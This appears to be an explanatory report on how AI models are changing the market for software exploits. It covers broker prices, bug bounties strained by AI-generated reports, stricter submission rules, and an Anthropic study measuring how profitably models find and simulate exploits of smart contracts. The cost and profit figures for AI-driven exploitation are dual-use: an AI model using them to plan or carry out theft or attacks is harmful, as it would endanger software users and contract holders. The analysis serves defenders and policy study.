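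The news site ForkLog reports in an undated article that Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits, the same as in 2024. If prices had kept growing at 25% a year, the iPhone maximum would have reached about $11 million by 2026. The unchanged prices could mean that growth has stopped, or only that Crowdfense has not updated its list.

There is better evidence that exploits have become quicker to make than that their prices have fallen. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit chain in six days. The article valued the chain, which used three flaws that Google has since fixed, at $250,000. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for Chrome exploits in 2024, so the price should fall if ordinary attackers can repeat XBOW's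 work, but no reported sale shows that it has. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), an essay published in August for the security firm Margin Research, describes the future of the exploit market as still hotly debated.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* predicts that unchecked reports will become cheap, reports with a tested fix will gain value, and reliable exploit chains will remain expensive. It made this prediction in May, before XBOW built its chain.

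### Bounties that rose and bounties that stopped

Bounties are public, but the software maker sets them, so they reflect what it wants to buy rather than the market price. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million for chains comparable to commercial spyware, with bonuses that can more than double it (Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025)). Apple presumably still found such chains rare and dangerous enough to be worth that much, although the offer predates the strongest language models.

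Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, a record and over 40% more than in 2024. The total could have risen because Google paid more per flaw or because people reported more flaws. Google has since changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favor the kinds of reports it finds most useful.

Other programs stopped paying or stopped accepting reports in 2026. The curl project ended its bounty in January. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for others, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in the spring. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source program.

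Before curl closed its bounty, the share of valid reports had fallen from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. The maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, instead of about seven. Google also blamed a surge of automated reports, many of them invalid, when it suspended its open-source bounty (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*; Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Invalid reports make a bounty more expensive to run without revealing more flaws, so these closures are not evidence that flaws have become easier to find.

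HackerOne gave the opposite reason, saying in a statement quoted by Forescout that AI-assisted research was "expanding vulnerability discovery across the ecosystem". If so, the program had too many real flaws to handle. The Center for Internet Security argues that changing the price of a report can't solve this problem, because people can check only so many reports.

Curl had both problems, one after the other. Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports, and their quality later improved. People were willing to find and report flaws without pay, which suggests that searching had come to take little effort. But money may never have been the main motive. A study of more than 3,800 program-months on HackerOne, cited in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), found that the size of the bounty had only a weak effect on the number of reports.

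### What stricter rules cost

Many programs have kept paying but made it harder to submit a report. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks, and the company announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. GitHub now requires a working demonstration, Cantina takes a deposit, and Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a payment.

These rules can also block good reports. The company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but received no bounty for some of them because reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

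Attackers don't submit reports, so stricter submission rules don't burden them. Oyama and colleagues include this in a model where researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports is free, the rules raise the software maker's costs from breaches and bounties by 9%, because attackers find flaws first more often.

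Fewer researchers also means fewer reports to check. By the example's figures, the rules start to save the maker money once checking reports makes up about 13% of its total costs. This threshold depends on the example's values and on a fixed bounty. With the same values, a maker that keeps adjusting its bounty to the number of researchers never gains from the rules.

### Smart contracts, where a flaw has a visible price

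The value of most flaws depends on who buys them. Smart contracts are an exception because a thief can take the money directly and anyone can see how much a contract holds. A study published by Anthropic (Xiao, Killian and colleagues) used smart contracts to measure how much money models could steal, running every attack in a simulator.

On 3 October 2025, two models searched 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 available to traders. Each model found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. An attacker would have made a profit of about $109 per exploit, a 6% return before labor costs.

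Halving the model fees would raise the profit on the two exploits from $218 to $1,956. The profit also depends on timing, because one of the flaws would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held the most money.

Other people soon found both flaws. An anonymous researcher rescued the money at risk from the first, and a real attacker used the second four days after the model found it, taking about $1,000. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show how little time a defender may have when many people search the same code for profitable flaws. The Anthropic team had tried to warn the developers, but one did not reply and the team found no way to contact the other.

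In a separate test on contracts that thieves had already robbed, the value of the models' simulated thefts doubled every 1.3 months over a year. That rate overstates how fast the models improved, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the value. The share of contracts they could exploit rose from 2% to 56% over the same year, doubling about every two and a half months. The amount stolen depended mainly on how much a contract held, and the researchers found no meaningful link between the amount stolen and the complexity of the contract's code.

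Later models are stronger. In the May 2026 tests by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts it tried, while the best model in the earlier study, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of 20. The two studies used different contracts, and thieves had already exploited all of them, so the newer result doesn't change the profit estimate.

Developers can run the same scan for $1.22 before release, when no attacker can reach the contract. But most smart contracts are hard to change after release, so a developer who skips the scan may be unable to fix a flaw later. Unlike exploits of most software, an exploit of a contract also yields money immediately, so prices for contracts don't carry over to phones or browsers.

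### What a change in price would mean

A fall in exploit prices could mean that exploits have become easier to make, but it could also result from better defense. Suppose a buyer values an exploit at $100,000 for each month it works. If it lasts a year, the buyer will pay up to $1.2 million. If defenders' models find the flaw and it is patched after four months, the most the buyer will pay falls by two thirds, to $400,000, even though exploits are no easier to make.

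| Price | How attackers could be gaining | How defenders could be gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Models make exploits plentiful | Faster fixes shorten the life of each exploit |
| Rises | AI tools let buyers use each exploit on more victims | Fixes and better defenses make exploits scarce |
| Stays the same | More exploits, and more buyers for them | Fewer exploits, and fewer buyers who want them |

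Prices can also change for reasons that have little to do with either side's skill. A war can raise demand. In February 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, which may discourage people from selling to it. Attackers will pay less for a zero-day if they can cheaply use stolen passwords instead, or exploits that a model builds from published patches.

Sales figures would help to separate these explanations, but brokers don't publish them. If prices fell while sales rose, exploits would probably have become more plentiful. If both fell, buyers would probably have lost interest, perhaps because exploits no longer lasted long enough. Williams's first sale was in April 2022, and the guilty plea came in October 2025. At that pace, court cases would not make confirmed prices from 2026 public until about 2029.
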